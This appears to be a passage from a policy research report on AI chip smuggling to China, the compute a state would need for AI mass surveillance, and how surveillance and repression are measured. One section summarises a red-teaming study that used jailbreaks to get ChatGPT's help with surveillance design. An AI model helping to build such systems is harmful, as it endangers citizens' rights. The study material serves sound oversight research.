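For the second side, resale inside China, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, taking both figures from reporters' accounts of the market. It then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which brings the estimate to about 700,000. Combining the two sides gives the median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

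Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. CNAS (2025) calculated that these made up 10 percent of China's training compute and 6 percent of its inference compute that year, again as medians of wide ranges. Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS, and Zakaria at ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as his starting point. Some estimates seem to disagree only because they use different units. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, which fits Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents because many of the chips are faster than an H100.

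Trade data provide a separate check. Two countries should record roughly the same trade between them, one as exports and the other as imports. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An exporter evading controls has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs, while the buyer has less reason to lie to Chinese customs because selling these chips is legal in China.

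At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Since Malaysia is only one route, this makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more plausible.

Customs data can overstate or understate shipments of AI hardware. Tom's Hardware notes that the Taiwanese figures put cheap laptops and AI servers under one heading. Smugglers also mislabel goods. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the shipment's papers described the servers as electric components. A search for server exports would have missed them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) counted only shipments whose records explicitly named restricted Nvidia chips, and found 50 on their way through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in all. That is less than half a percent of the gap Juniewicz found, which shows how little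 the strictest method can catch.

### How many chips would it take to read everyone's messages?

A chip count means little unless we know what a government would do with the chips. The illustrative estimate below is for the AI surveillance that Amodei fears, in a country of 50 million people. A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

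| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 million | Assumption |
| Text per person per day | 20,000 tokens | Assumption, about 15,000 English words |
| All text per day | 10^12 tokens | 50 million × 20,000 |
| Model | 10 billion active parameters | Assumption |
| Operations per token | 2 × 10^10 | Rule of thumb: two per active parameter |
| Operations per day | 2 × 10^22 | 10^12 × 2 × 10^10 |
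| Peak speed of one H100 | 10^15 operations per second | Colossus's total speed divided by its 200,000 chips |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 40 percent | Assumption |
| Operations per H100 per day | 3.5 × 10^19 | 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds |
| H100s needed | About 580 | 2 × 10^22 ÷ 3.5 × 10^19 |

The hardware would cost about $20 million at Colossus's cost per chip of about $35,000. One dealer told reporters that Chinese companies ordered smuggled chips 200 or 300 at a time, so two or three such orders would be enough.

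A model 100 times larger would need about 58,000 H100s, at a cost of $2 billion. That is more than a quarter of the chips in Colossus and out of reach for most governments. But a government could have the small model read all the text and pass only the most suspicious 1 percent to the large one, which would add just 580 chips.

The result changes in proportion to each assumption. If the chips ran at 10 percent of their peak speed instead of 40 percent, the small model would need about 2,300 chips. Comparing each message with years of a person's earlier messages would take more compute, perhaps several times as much.

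The estimate covers only reading the text. The government would first have to collect it, which is difficult where people use encrypted apps, and transcribe recorded speech. It would also have to handle the false alerts that Anastasopoulos and Lian warn about. If the system wrongly flagged 1 percent of the population each day, it would produce 500,000 false alerts. An officer who spent 15 minutes on each could clear 32 in an eight-hour shift, so the police would need more than 15,000 officers just to review them. A poor state would probably find it harder to get access to the messages and people to follow up the alerts than to get the chips.

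Several other misuses take as little compute or less. Matching faces or licence plates takes specialised models far smaller than a chatbot, and Xinjiang's policing platform used simple rules to decide whom to flag. Writing propaganda for each person individually is also feasible. A thousand tokens a day for each of 50 million people is a twentieth of the reading load. Writing uses chips less efficiently than reading, but even at 4 percent of peak speed the small model would need about 290 H100s.

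Training a leading model requires frontier-scale compute. At equal efficiency, 580 H100s would need about 94 years to do what Colossus can do in 100 days. Frontier-scale compute is also necessary for running huge numbers of copies of the best models, for example to speed up weapons research or to find flaws in another country's software faster than its defenders can fix them. In both cases, a country needs more compute than a rival has.

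So total compute is a reasonable way to rank countries by the danger they pose to other countries, but a poor way to rank them by the danger to their own people. Germany, last in TRG's top ten, has 51,000 H100-equivalents, which is 88 times what the small model would need in a country of 50 million. For domestic surveillance, it would make more sense to check whether a state can get a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and then look at its access to data, its police and its courts.

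### Could a host government seize a foreign datacenter?

Suppose an American company runs 100,000 H100s in an autocracy, and the government sends soldiers to occupy the site, the kind of seizure Amodei worries about. The government then has the chips, the buildings and probably the electricity, but whether it has a working AI system depends on several other things.

A government that seized a company's data center would need people who can run the machines. Local technicians might stay, willingly or not, but foreign engineers might already have left, and the software that assigns work to the chips may depend on the company's systems abroad. The company could use those systems to cancel passwords, erase data and cut off the site, which would stop work for a time. The government could then wipe the machines and install other software, unless the hardware itself required outside permission to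 run. The location checks that Tavenner discusses would not help much, because they show where a chip is and seized chips have not moved.

The company would try hardest to protect the weights of its own models. If it encrypted them and kept the keys abroad, the soldiers might find nothing they could use. But the government could install an open-weight model instead.

A shortage of spare parts is a slower problem. The government would have to smuggle in replacements for broken chips, cables and cooling equipment, or take them from other machines. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and it could replace none, 59 percent would still work after five years. Its position relative to other powers would worsen much faster, because at the current rate of growth, the world would be adding about 16 times as much new compute each quarter in three years as it does now.

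Seizing the chips would thus be of little lasting use to a state that wanted to compete at the frontier. It would provide more than enough compute for surveillance, since even a tenth of the chips would be 17 times the 580 in the estimate. But a government that wants only 580 chips could buy them, or rent them for around $10 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, without scaring off other foreign investors as a seizure would.

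Quiet pressure on the operator seems a more realistic danger. A host government could make permits or electricity depend on the company's cooperation, and the company might comply to protect its investment. The finding of Richardson and colleagues matters here because an American operator also has to answer to Washington, which could forbid it to cooperate. Large foreign datacenters in an autocracy deserve attention, but TRG's ranking in effect counts all of them as the host's own capability, which exaggerates what the host government can use.

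### Would a chatbot help to build the system?

A government that has chips and a model still needs people who can design the system and write the software. A chatbot could supply some of that skill. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), a study with Nicholas Vincent at Simon Fraser University in Canada, tested how readily ChatGPT would supply it.

The researchers wrote 110 requests in seven categories, such as planning camera networks, writing surveillance software, profiling individuals and producing disinformation. Half were in plain language, and half used jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. They sent the requests through the public website between March and May 2026, without logging in, and read every answer themselves.

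ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. When the researchers repeated the 22 failures with a standard jailbreak text in front, eight more succeeded. Of the 55 requests written as jailbreaks, 40 succeeded. Counting only first attempts, ChatGPT helped with 73 of the 110 requests, or 66 percent. It helped with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as designing a social credit system, and with 80 percent of those about planning infrastructure. It helped least with disinformation and censorship, at 44 percent. Some answers began with a refusal but then supplied much of the requested material. Two other AI models graded the same answers and agreed with the human verdict between 84 and 96 percent of the time.

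The 66 percent figure describes this set of requests, not ChatGPT's compliance in general. The researchers developed the requests by trying them on ChatGPT, and say they did not design the set to represent what users ask. They sent each request only once in each form, and OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model answered. Some requests also have ordinary uses, such as monitoring tired lorry drivers or designing a city's camera network, so an assistant that refused them all would be useless to many honest engineers. The researchers did not build the systems to see whether the advice worked, or measure how much it added to what a competent engineer already knows. They do show that ChatGPT often helps when asked plainly, so its refusals are a weak barrier.

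A company that runs its own model can also limit misuse by watching for it and closing accounts. Hussain recounts that in February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The tool was meant to find human rights protests and report them to the Chinese authorities.

Open-weight models remove that barrier. The developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. A government that runs one on its own chips has no provider to close its account, and it can retrain the model to stop refusing. It could use the same model to write the software and to read the messages. Export controls would do little to stop it, because it needs so few chips.

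## How is surveillance infrastructure counted, and does it increase repression?

Surveillance infrastructure consists of the cameras, interception systems, databases and analysis software a state uses to observe people, and the links between them. A government needs it to collect citizens' messages before it can use AI to read them. Analysts count this infrastructure on the assumption that states with more of it repress more. The main count is now several years old, and most of the careful tests of the assumption come from China.

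### The AI Global Surveillance Index

Steven Feldstein compiled the Carnegie Endowment's count, known as the AI Global Surveillance Index. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, counted a country as a user if he could document at least one of three kinds of system there:

- a smart-city or safe-city platform, which gathers data from sensors and cameras across a city and has a direct link to public security
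- facial recognition, which matches camera images to a database of faces
- smart policing, which uses data analysis to guide patrols and investigations or to predict crime

He left out technologies such as cloud computing, which these systems need but which also have many other uses.

One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public sources, mostly from 2017 to 2019. They trusted major international newspapers most and national media next, and used blogs and other web articles only when several sources agreed. They found that at least 75 of 176 countries used AI surveillance. Another eight, including Belarus, Hungary and Turkmenistan, showed signs of it but were not counted because the evidence was too thin.

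This method counts only what someone has published. A country with an active press and open procurement records is more likely to appear than one that buys in secret, which may partly explain why 51 percent of advanced democracies were counted as users but only 37 percent of closed autocracies were. Feldstein concludes that regime type is a poor predictor of which countries adopt the technology.

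Feldstein found that military spending was a better predictor of AI surveillance. Of the 50 countries that spend most on their armed forces, 40 (80 percent) had AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126 (28 percent). His explanation is that big military spenders tend to have more money, more technical skill and more threats to worry about.

The size of a country may also explain some of the link, because a country counts as a user if even one system is documented anywhere in it. If every city has the same 5 percent chance of having a documented system, a country with five cities has a 23 percent chance of being counted, and a country with 50 cities has a 92 percent chance.

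### The suppliers

Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, according to Feldstein, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. Japan's NEC, the largest supplier from outside China and the United States, supplied 14. American companies supplied 32, led by IBM with 11 and Palantir with nine. Chinese sales often come with cheap state loans, which helped countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uzbekistan buy systems they might not otherwise have bought.

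Amodei counts Chinese companies' sales of surveillance technology abroad among his reasons for ranking the Chinese Communist Party first. The sales figures alone only weakly support that ranking, because Chinese companies also sell to democracies, and repressive governments rarely depend on one country for their equipment. Saudi Arabia, for example, bought safe-city systems from China's Huawei, mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE and facial recognition cameras from Japan's NEC.

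A more serious accusation is that suppliers help governments carry out surveillance after the sale. Feldstein cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia had helped officials spy on political opponents, partly by intercepting encrypted messages. This finding does not establish whether Beijing directs the trade in surveillance technology. In Thailand, an interior ministry official told Feldstein's project that China had not offered any AI and that Thais had to ask for it.

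Companies' own figures can also overstate the spread of surveillance. Huawei reportedly had smart-city technology in 90 countries in 2018, but Feldstein could document AI surveillance technology from the company in only 50. The term "smart city" is broad. A Thai minister boasted of a smart city in Phuket that, according to a local technology expert, was free Wi-Fi for tourists.

### The 2022 update

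*AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the count of users to 97 and added a category for social media monitoring.

| | 2019 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries assessed | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with at least one system | 75 (43%) | 97 (54%) |
| Smart-city or safe-city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
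| Social media surveillance | Not counted | 38 |

Some of the growth must be real, but the two editions cannot show how much, because a second search finds systems that the first one missed, and the new category gave countries another way to qualify.

The index's data end in March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and no later edition appears to exist. It therefore describes an earlier generation of technology and contains nothing about governments that use language models to read messages.

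A different measure, Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2026), covers 2004 to 2024 and scores what governments do online separately from what they are able to do. It relies on expert ratings and does not count equipment, so it cannot replace the older index.

### From devices to consequences

Feldstein's count records only whether a country uses AI surveillance. In 2017 Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes high-definition cameras and a command centre that could detect unusual movements, and that gift is enough for France to count as a user. China also counts as a user, and its police in Xinjiang have used AI surveillance to select people for detention camps. Feldstein knew that a yes-or-no count would treat such cases alike. He chose it because he had so little information about how governments used their systems that any finer score would have reflected the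 researcher's own bias.

His caution was reasonable for a survey of 176 countries by a very small team. A researcher with better evidence about fewer countries could use a four-step scale.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Devices present | Cameras, interception equipment or analysis software are installed and working | Contracts, photographs, technical tests |
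| 2. Databases linked | One search brings up records from several agencies | Manuals, leaked software, data-sharing rules |
| 3. People identified | Officials use the system to pick out particular individuals | Search logs, lists of matches, case files |
| 4. Consequences imposed | Someone is worse off because of the identification | Detention lists, court records, interviews |

Many surveillance projects stall before they become effective. Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* recounts that the Pakistani government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed level or rose over the next several years. People he interviewed in the Philippines dismissed their government's Chinese equipment as "security theater". Facial recognition can also be inaccurate. An independent report on its use by London's police, published by 2019,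 found an error rate of 81 percent.

For the fourth step, a researcher should also record what conduct led to the consequence and whether the person could challenge it before an independent judge. These two facts distinguish repression from lawful policing, which also imposes consequences, such as when police use facial recognition to catch a murderer.

The scale would separate the three hypothetical countries much better than a yes-or-no count. Tarsk made a single software purchase but reaches the fourth step because its police used protest footage to jail 300 people. Meridon has far better equipment and has linked its databases, but nobody has shown that these led to its few dozen political arrests, so on present evidence it is at the second step. Halvia's proposal to merge police and welfare records would take it to the second step, and an observer could anticipate that before anyone was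 harmed.

A higher step means that someone has documented more of the chain from camera to punishment, so secretive states will tend to score too low. The number of people affected at each step also matters, because a country where police misused a camera once reaches the fourth step but should not be ranked beside one that detains thousands.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang

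Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to collect data about residents and decide whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the code. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the results. By then, according to credible estimates, up to one million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims were in "political education" camps.

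The first step of the scale is easy to document. The platform receives data from checkpoints, cameras (some with facial recognition), and devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. People also collect much of the data. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials on regular visits to homes, where they enter details such as a person's height and the colour of their car.

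At the second step, the platform files all this under each person's national identity number, along with records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Its reach beyond Xinjiang is uncertain. When officials investigate someone they have lost track of, the app lists "has left Xinjiang" as a possible answer. If the platform were connected to police systems in other provinces, it would presumably already have that information.

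At the third step, the platform flags individuals. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform appears to work by simple conditional rules. Under one rule, the police should investigate a driver who is not the car's registered owner. Other rules flag people who use more electricity than normal, use a phone registered to someone else, or have installed any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp.

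The evidence for the fourth step is a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes how the organisation checked it. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives, and a foreign phone number on the list still worked and belonged to the sister of a detainee the report calls Ms. T. The platform had flagged Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from that number in March 2017.

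The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but did not accuse even those people of violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative. Others were listed for studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off their phones or being born after 1980. The detainees had no lawyers or trials.

Simple rules produced the alerts, but officials then assessed each person and decided who went to a camp. Sania and colleagues are nearly right to say that the rules themselves decided whom to detain. Human Rights Watch examined the app but could not see inside the central system, which may have used more advanced analysis.

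An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that the authorities set arrest quotas for each area, and officers began to pick up drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, to clear their alerts quickly, tired officials asked villagers leading questions ("you were working the fields?") and entered the expected answer. At the height of the campaign, the quotas therefore mattered more than the software's accuracy, and better prediction would not have helped people who were arrested to fill a quota.

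The list contains only people whom officials detained, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of the people flagged by the platform went free.

The company that built the platform also built a similar one in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. A procurement document from January 2020 puts the price at nearly $43 million. It is unclear how the police there use it, so Yinchuan reaches the second step on present evidence, while Xinjiang reaches the fourth with very similar technology.

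### Police purchases and protest in China

Xinjiang shows that surveillance technology can serve mass repression, but not that the technology caused any of it, since the government might have used informers and paper files to fill the camps anyway. To find out whether surveillance increases repression, researchers need to compare places that differ in surveillance but are otherwise alike.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures, the administrative areas below the province. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition AI companies. They matched these contracts to 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020.

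They first found that unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, security agencies there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. That is a big rise in unrest, about 18 incidents in a quarter, compared with an average of 2.4 per prefecture. The agencies had bought only slightly more than usual just before the unrest, so they seem to have been reacting to it.

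The effect of AI on unrest is hard to measure because police buy it where people protest, and a place with unrest in one quarter tends to have unrest again in the next. A simple comparison would therefore show the most unrest where police had the most AI, even if the AI reduced unrest.

To get around this, Beraja and colleagues looked for a source of unrest that the police do not control. They combined 18 measures of local weather with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. One of the best predictors was thunder on a day with protests elsewhere. They then tested whether the same conditions produced less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more AI.

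| What the police or another agency already had | Change in the unrest that conducive weather produced |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more police AI | Down by a quarter |
| One standard deviation more of police AI and cameras combined | Down by about half |
| More high-resolution cameras alone | No effective reduction |
| More AI in agencies such as hospitals and schools | No clear reduction |

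If the weather would otherwise have set off eight incidents in a prefecture, the extra police AI would cut them to six, and AI with matching cameras would cut them to about four. In these data, cameras reduced incidents only where the police also had software to recognise the people in the pictures, which is a problem for rankings based on the number of cameras.

The estimate of a quarter is not very precise. In two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues report, it is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The result for AI and cameras together is firmer. The design also depends heavily on unrest elsewhere, because weather alone does not strongly predict protest.

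The other difficulty is that the AI was not distributed at random. Police forces that bought it may have recruited informers or tightened control in some other way at the same time. The researchers tested several such explanations and found that differences in past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders did not account for the result. The finding about hospitals and schools also suggests that the AI prefectures were not just richer or better governed. But none of these data would reveal a secret network of informers.

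Xinjiang has little weight in the study. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, and the provincial government signed almost 40 percent of the contracts in Xinjiang. So the results describe ordinary policing in the rest of China better than they describe Xinjiang's detention camps.

The study measures protest, and a fall in protest does not by itself show that repression rose. People may have stayed at home because the police arrested the organisers or because they feared being recognised. The government gains control in both cases, but a human rights group could count arrests only in the first.

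### Linked databases and arrests

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) measured repression itself. In Xu's theory, a dictator does not know which citizens are determined opponents, because people hide their views for fear of punishment. The dictator can fund welfare or public services for everyone, so that moderate critics have less reason to join the determined ones. Surveillance gives the dictator another choice, which is to identify the determined opponents and arrest them. Arresting a few hundred people costs less than providing benefits to half a million.

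An invented example shows how surveillance could change a government's choice between paying a benefit and detaining people. A county of 500,000 people can pay each person 100 yuan a year, at a total cost of 50 million yuan, or detain suspected protest organisers at 20,000 yuan each per year. It has 10,000 suspects, of whom 200 are likely organisers. Detaining all the suspects would cost 200 million yuan, so the county pays the benefit. It then links its databases and cuts the list to 500 people. Detaining them costs 10 million yuan, which is 40 million less than the benefit, even though at least 300 of them would never have organised a protest.

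Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, which China's central government began funding in 2001. The first phase built population databases, systems for tracking identity cards and tools for monitoring the internet. The second phase added street cameras. Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes over the same years in counties that did not have it yet. Where the system was complete, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They also spent less on welfare and agriculture and provided fewer other public goods.

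This is the most direct evidence that surveillance increases repression, but it has two limits. Part of the extra security spending may simply have paid for the surveillance system, so arrests are the better measure. The police ministry also chose where to start, and if it picked counties where it expected trouble, arrests there might have risen anyway. The results held when Xu allowed for earlier levels of repression and compared counties with similar histories, but these checks cannot fully rule out that officials knew of coming trouble that the data did not reflect.

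Much of the surveillance Xu studied did not involve AI. A county could have had the databases, identity-card tracking and internet monitoring without any system that would count in Feldstein's index. Xu's results suggest that linked databases, the second step of the scale, deserve more weight in a ranking than they usually get.

In an interview with Cheung (2024), Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese politics, describes China's approach as "preventive repression", in which the state acts before anything has happened. He argues that it relies more on the Communist Party's organisation and its human informers than on facial recognition. The home visits in Xinjiang fit his view well. But Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits were desk officers. This suggests that the technology is starting to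 replace some of the labour Pei describes.

### How citizens react

Most people never come near arrest, and surveillance may affect them differently. Chen and Zhan (*Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, 2025) argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens over time as people get used to being watched and learn how much they can get away with. If the effect on protest weakens in the same way, the drop that Beraja and colleagues found could shrink too, though organisers have more to fear than people who break minor rules.

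Citizens may also object once they see what a system is for. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) describes two survey experiments that the same researchers ran with more than 2,000 respondents in China. They asked about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places. In their account, people weigh the benefits of surveillance against its risks, and their reaction depends both on how intrusive it is and on whether they know the state means to control them. A government therefore has a reason to present a new system as a convenience, as Moscow did with face payment on its metro. Surveys on this subject are less reliable in China because some respondents will worry about who will read their answers.

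### Evidence from other countries

The Chinese results may not apply to the countries that buy Chinese equipment. Feldstein quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who in 2020 called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms outside China "thin to nonexistent". Chinese surveillance technology was by then in use in more than 80 countries.

Beraja and colleagues help explain why so much surveillance technology is for sale. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, although exports were rare, with only 176 deals found among 7,837 companies. Repression at home can therefore make a country's surveillance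 industry more competitive abroad, even if the government has no plan to spread its methods.

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares countries to study how new technologies affect protest and the survival of dictatorships. Democracy Digest reports figures from the same researchers showing that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, but has lasted nearly 25 since then. They argue that digital tools help autocrats deal with mass protest, which has become the most serious threat to them.

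The timing is consistent with an effect of technology, but other things changed as well. Xu notes that military juntas are less stable than other dictatorships and have become rarer over the past 30 years. Suppose juntas last five years on average and other dictatorships 25. If half of all dictatorships are juntas, the overall average is 15 years. If only a tenth are, the average rises to 23, even though no regime has become more secure. The longer average is therefore weak evidence of technology's effect unless researchers compare regimes of the same kind.

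Other comparisons show no simple link between technology and repression. Daminov examined 83 non-democratic regimes and found that some technologically advanced ones seldom use covert repression, such as spying on and harassing opponents, while some with little technology use it much more.

### Cause, effect and amplification

If repressive governments buy more surveillance technology, a ranking will show surveillance and repression together even where the technology changes nothing. Causation can also run in both directions. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) points out that governments decide how much to spend on preventing protest based on what they expect their opponents to do, while opponents plan around what they expect from the government. A state might buy a great deal of surveillance equipment because it expects a protest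 that then never happens. An analyst who saw only the purchase and the lack of protest could not tell whether the equipment had prevented a protest or the government had been wrong to expect one.

A common view is that surveillance technology amplifies whatever a government already does. Feldstein comes close to this view, arguing that surveillance tools do not produce repression by themselves and that it matters most whether a country already has a pattern of abuse, a tradition of law and independent institutions. The contrast within China supports him. According to Human Rights Watch, Xinjiang's systems are unusually intrusive, but their basic design resembles what police are building across the country. The mass camps appeared in Xinjiang, where the leadership had ordered a campaign against an ethnic minority.

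Amplification alone cannot explain Xu's results, however. In the counties he studied, the technology made existing repression more efficient, but it also changed what local governments chose to do, because arrests became cheaper than public services. Willingness to repress may therefore depend partly on capability, and a ranking that scores them separately will underestimate a state whose databases are improving. Xu's theory applies to stable dictatorships, but in a democracy, courts and voters could make the same arrests much riskier for the government.

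Surveillance can also weaken constraint, because it covers officials as well as citizens. The Xinjiang app scores its users on how well they complete their tasks and lets superiors check on them. As part of the campaign there, authorities have detained officials they suspected of disloyalty. An officer who might once have quietly ignored an order now leaves a record of doing so. Some officials still got around the surveillance by asking leading questions in the villages, but they had to enter false answers to do it.

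## How is repression documented and turned into scores?

A count of surveillance systems leaves out what governments do to people, so analysts often use scores from two organisations that assess evidence of repression. Freedom House, an American non-profit, publishes *Freedom on the Net*, which covers internet freedom, and *Freedom in the World*, which covers political rights and civil liberties. V-Dem (short for Varieties of Democracy), whose regime classes appeared earlier, asks experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions. Neither gives countries a separate score for AI-enabled repression.

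### Questions and points in *Freedom on the Net*

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* lists 21 questions, each worth three to six points. A country gets more points for a freer situation.

| Category | Questions | Maximum points | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to access | 5 | 25 | Shutdowns, cost, state control of internet providers |
| Limits on content | 8 | 35 | Blocked websites, forced deletions, propaganda, self-censorship |
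| Violations of user rights | 8 | 40 | Arrests for posts, surveillance, limits on encryption, violence |

A total of 70 or more makes a country Free, 40 to 69 Partly Free, and anything lower Not Free.

A single question, worth six points, covers state surveillance, and AI is one of nine matters researchers consider when scoring it, along with spyware, phone searches and court oversight. A government that began reading all its citizens' messages with AI and changed nothing else could lose at most six points on that question, or none if it already scored zero. Automated censorship and propaganda come under other questions, but the total score is still a poor measure of AI misuse, partly because up to nine points depend mainly on the quality and price of internet connections. A poor country can therefore lose points without repressing anyone. The answers on surveillance, arrests and propaganda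 are more useful for ranking misuse than the total.

Until 2024, Freedom House had an outside researcher or organisation propose each country's scores and defend them at a regional meeting, where other participants could challenge and change them. Freedom House staff then reviewed all the scores. In 2025 Freedom House cut this process to save money. Its own staff did the research and scoring, and outside experts checked the scores of most countries.

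### How V-Dem reconciles its experts

V-Dem has worked with more than 4,200 experts. Typically five to ten of them rate the same country on a question such as how hard the government tries to censor the media, often on a scale from 0 to 4. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) found that each expert's rating typically differs from the group's average by almost one point.

Experts disagree partly because they apply different standards. If the true level of media freedom in a country is 2.6, a strict expert who gives a 3 only above 2.8 will answer 2, while a lenient one who gives a 3 from 2.2 upwards will answer 3. V-Dem's statistical model estimates each expert's cut-offs by comparing their answers with other experts' answers on the same cases, and it gives less weight to experts whose answers are erratic. It produces a best estimate with an uncertainty interval, which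 is wider when the experts disagree more. V-Dem then combines many of these estimates into indices from 0 to 1, such as its Liberal Democracy Index.

The intervals show that some regime classifications are uncertain. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 87 democracies, but 13 of them are so close to the dividing line that they may be autocracies, and eight autocracies may be democracies. The number of democracies could therefore be from 74 to 95. V-Dem also recalculates the scores for all past years in each new edition, so a comparison of 2020 with 2025 should use the latest dataset for both years.

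The V-Dem indicators closest to digital repression come from the Digital Society Project, a set of questions in the same expert survey. They cover government monitoring of social media, censorship of social media, filtering of websites, internet shutdowns, false information spread by the government at home, and arrests for political content online. None of them enters the Liberal Democracy Index, V-Dem's most quoted figure, so a government could start monitoring everyone's posts without directly changing the country's score. The index's indicators of free expression concern the press, broadcasting, universities and open discussion.

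### The 2026 results

*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the main essay of *Freedom on the Net 2026*, reports that internet freedom declined for the 16th year in a row. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries covered and improved in eight. Iran had the largest decline and joined China and Myanmar among the worst environments, while Estonia was the freest. Iranian authorities killed thousands of people during protests in January 2026 and imprisoned around 50,000. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, the authorities cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days.

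V-Dem finds that 44 countries, home to 41 percent of the world's people, are moving towards autocracy, while only 18 are moving towards democracy. It now classes the United States as an electoral democracy, but the country is close enough to the threshold that it may still be a liberal democracy. The biggest American decline was in the score for Congress's ability to constrain the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year.

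Freedom House recorded a much smaller change in the United States. *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) lowered the country's *Freedom in the World* score by three points and still rates it Free.

| Measure | Period | US score |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 2024 to 2025 | From 0.75 to 0.57 |
| *Freedom in the World* | During 2025 | Down 3 points out of 100 |
| *Freedom on the Net* | June 2025 to May 2026 | Unchanged at 73 out of 100 |

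Much of the gap probably comes from what each measure covers. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World FAQ* explains that a country gets 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, so a one-point drop on three of them produces the whole American decline. V-Dem's index concentrates on elections and restraints on the executive, and most of the change was in the restraints. It is therefore better for ranking vulnerability, since a government that wants to misuse AI has to get past those restraints. It is less suitable for measuring present misuse, because a weaker Congress does not mean that anyone has yet been watched or jailed.

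### From 72 countries to 38

*Freedom on the Net* covered 72 countries in 2025. Freedom House paused 34 of them for 2026 and appealed for donations in the same notice. The likely cause is the loss of US government funding, which had paid for a substantial part of the project. *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025) reports that the freeze on US foreign aid in January 2025 led to the end of more than 80 percent of Freedom House's programmes. Other donors kept the 2025 edition going, but the organisation had to end its long-standing contracts with researchers. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in 2026 Freedom House again relied on staff-written summaries and consulted outside experts on only some countries.

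Freedom House chose the 38 countries for 2026 to represent different regions, regime types and kinds of internet control. This is a sensible way to illustrate global trends on a small budget, but the countries are not a random sample. Conditions worsened in 27 of 72 countries (38 percent) in 2025 and in 16 of 38 (42 percent) in 2026, a difference that may come entirely from the choice of countries.

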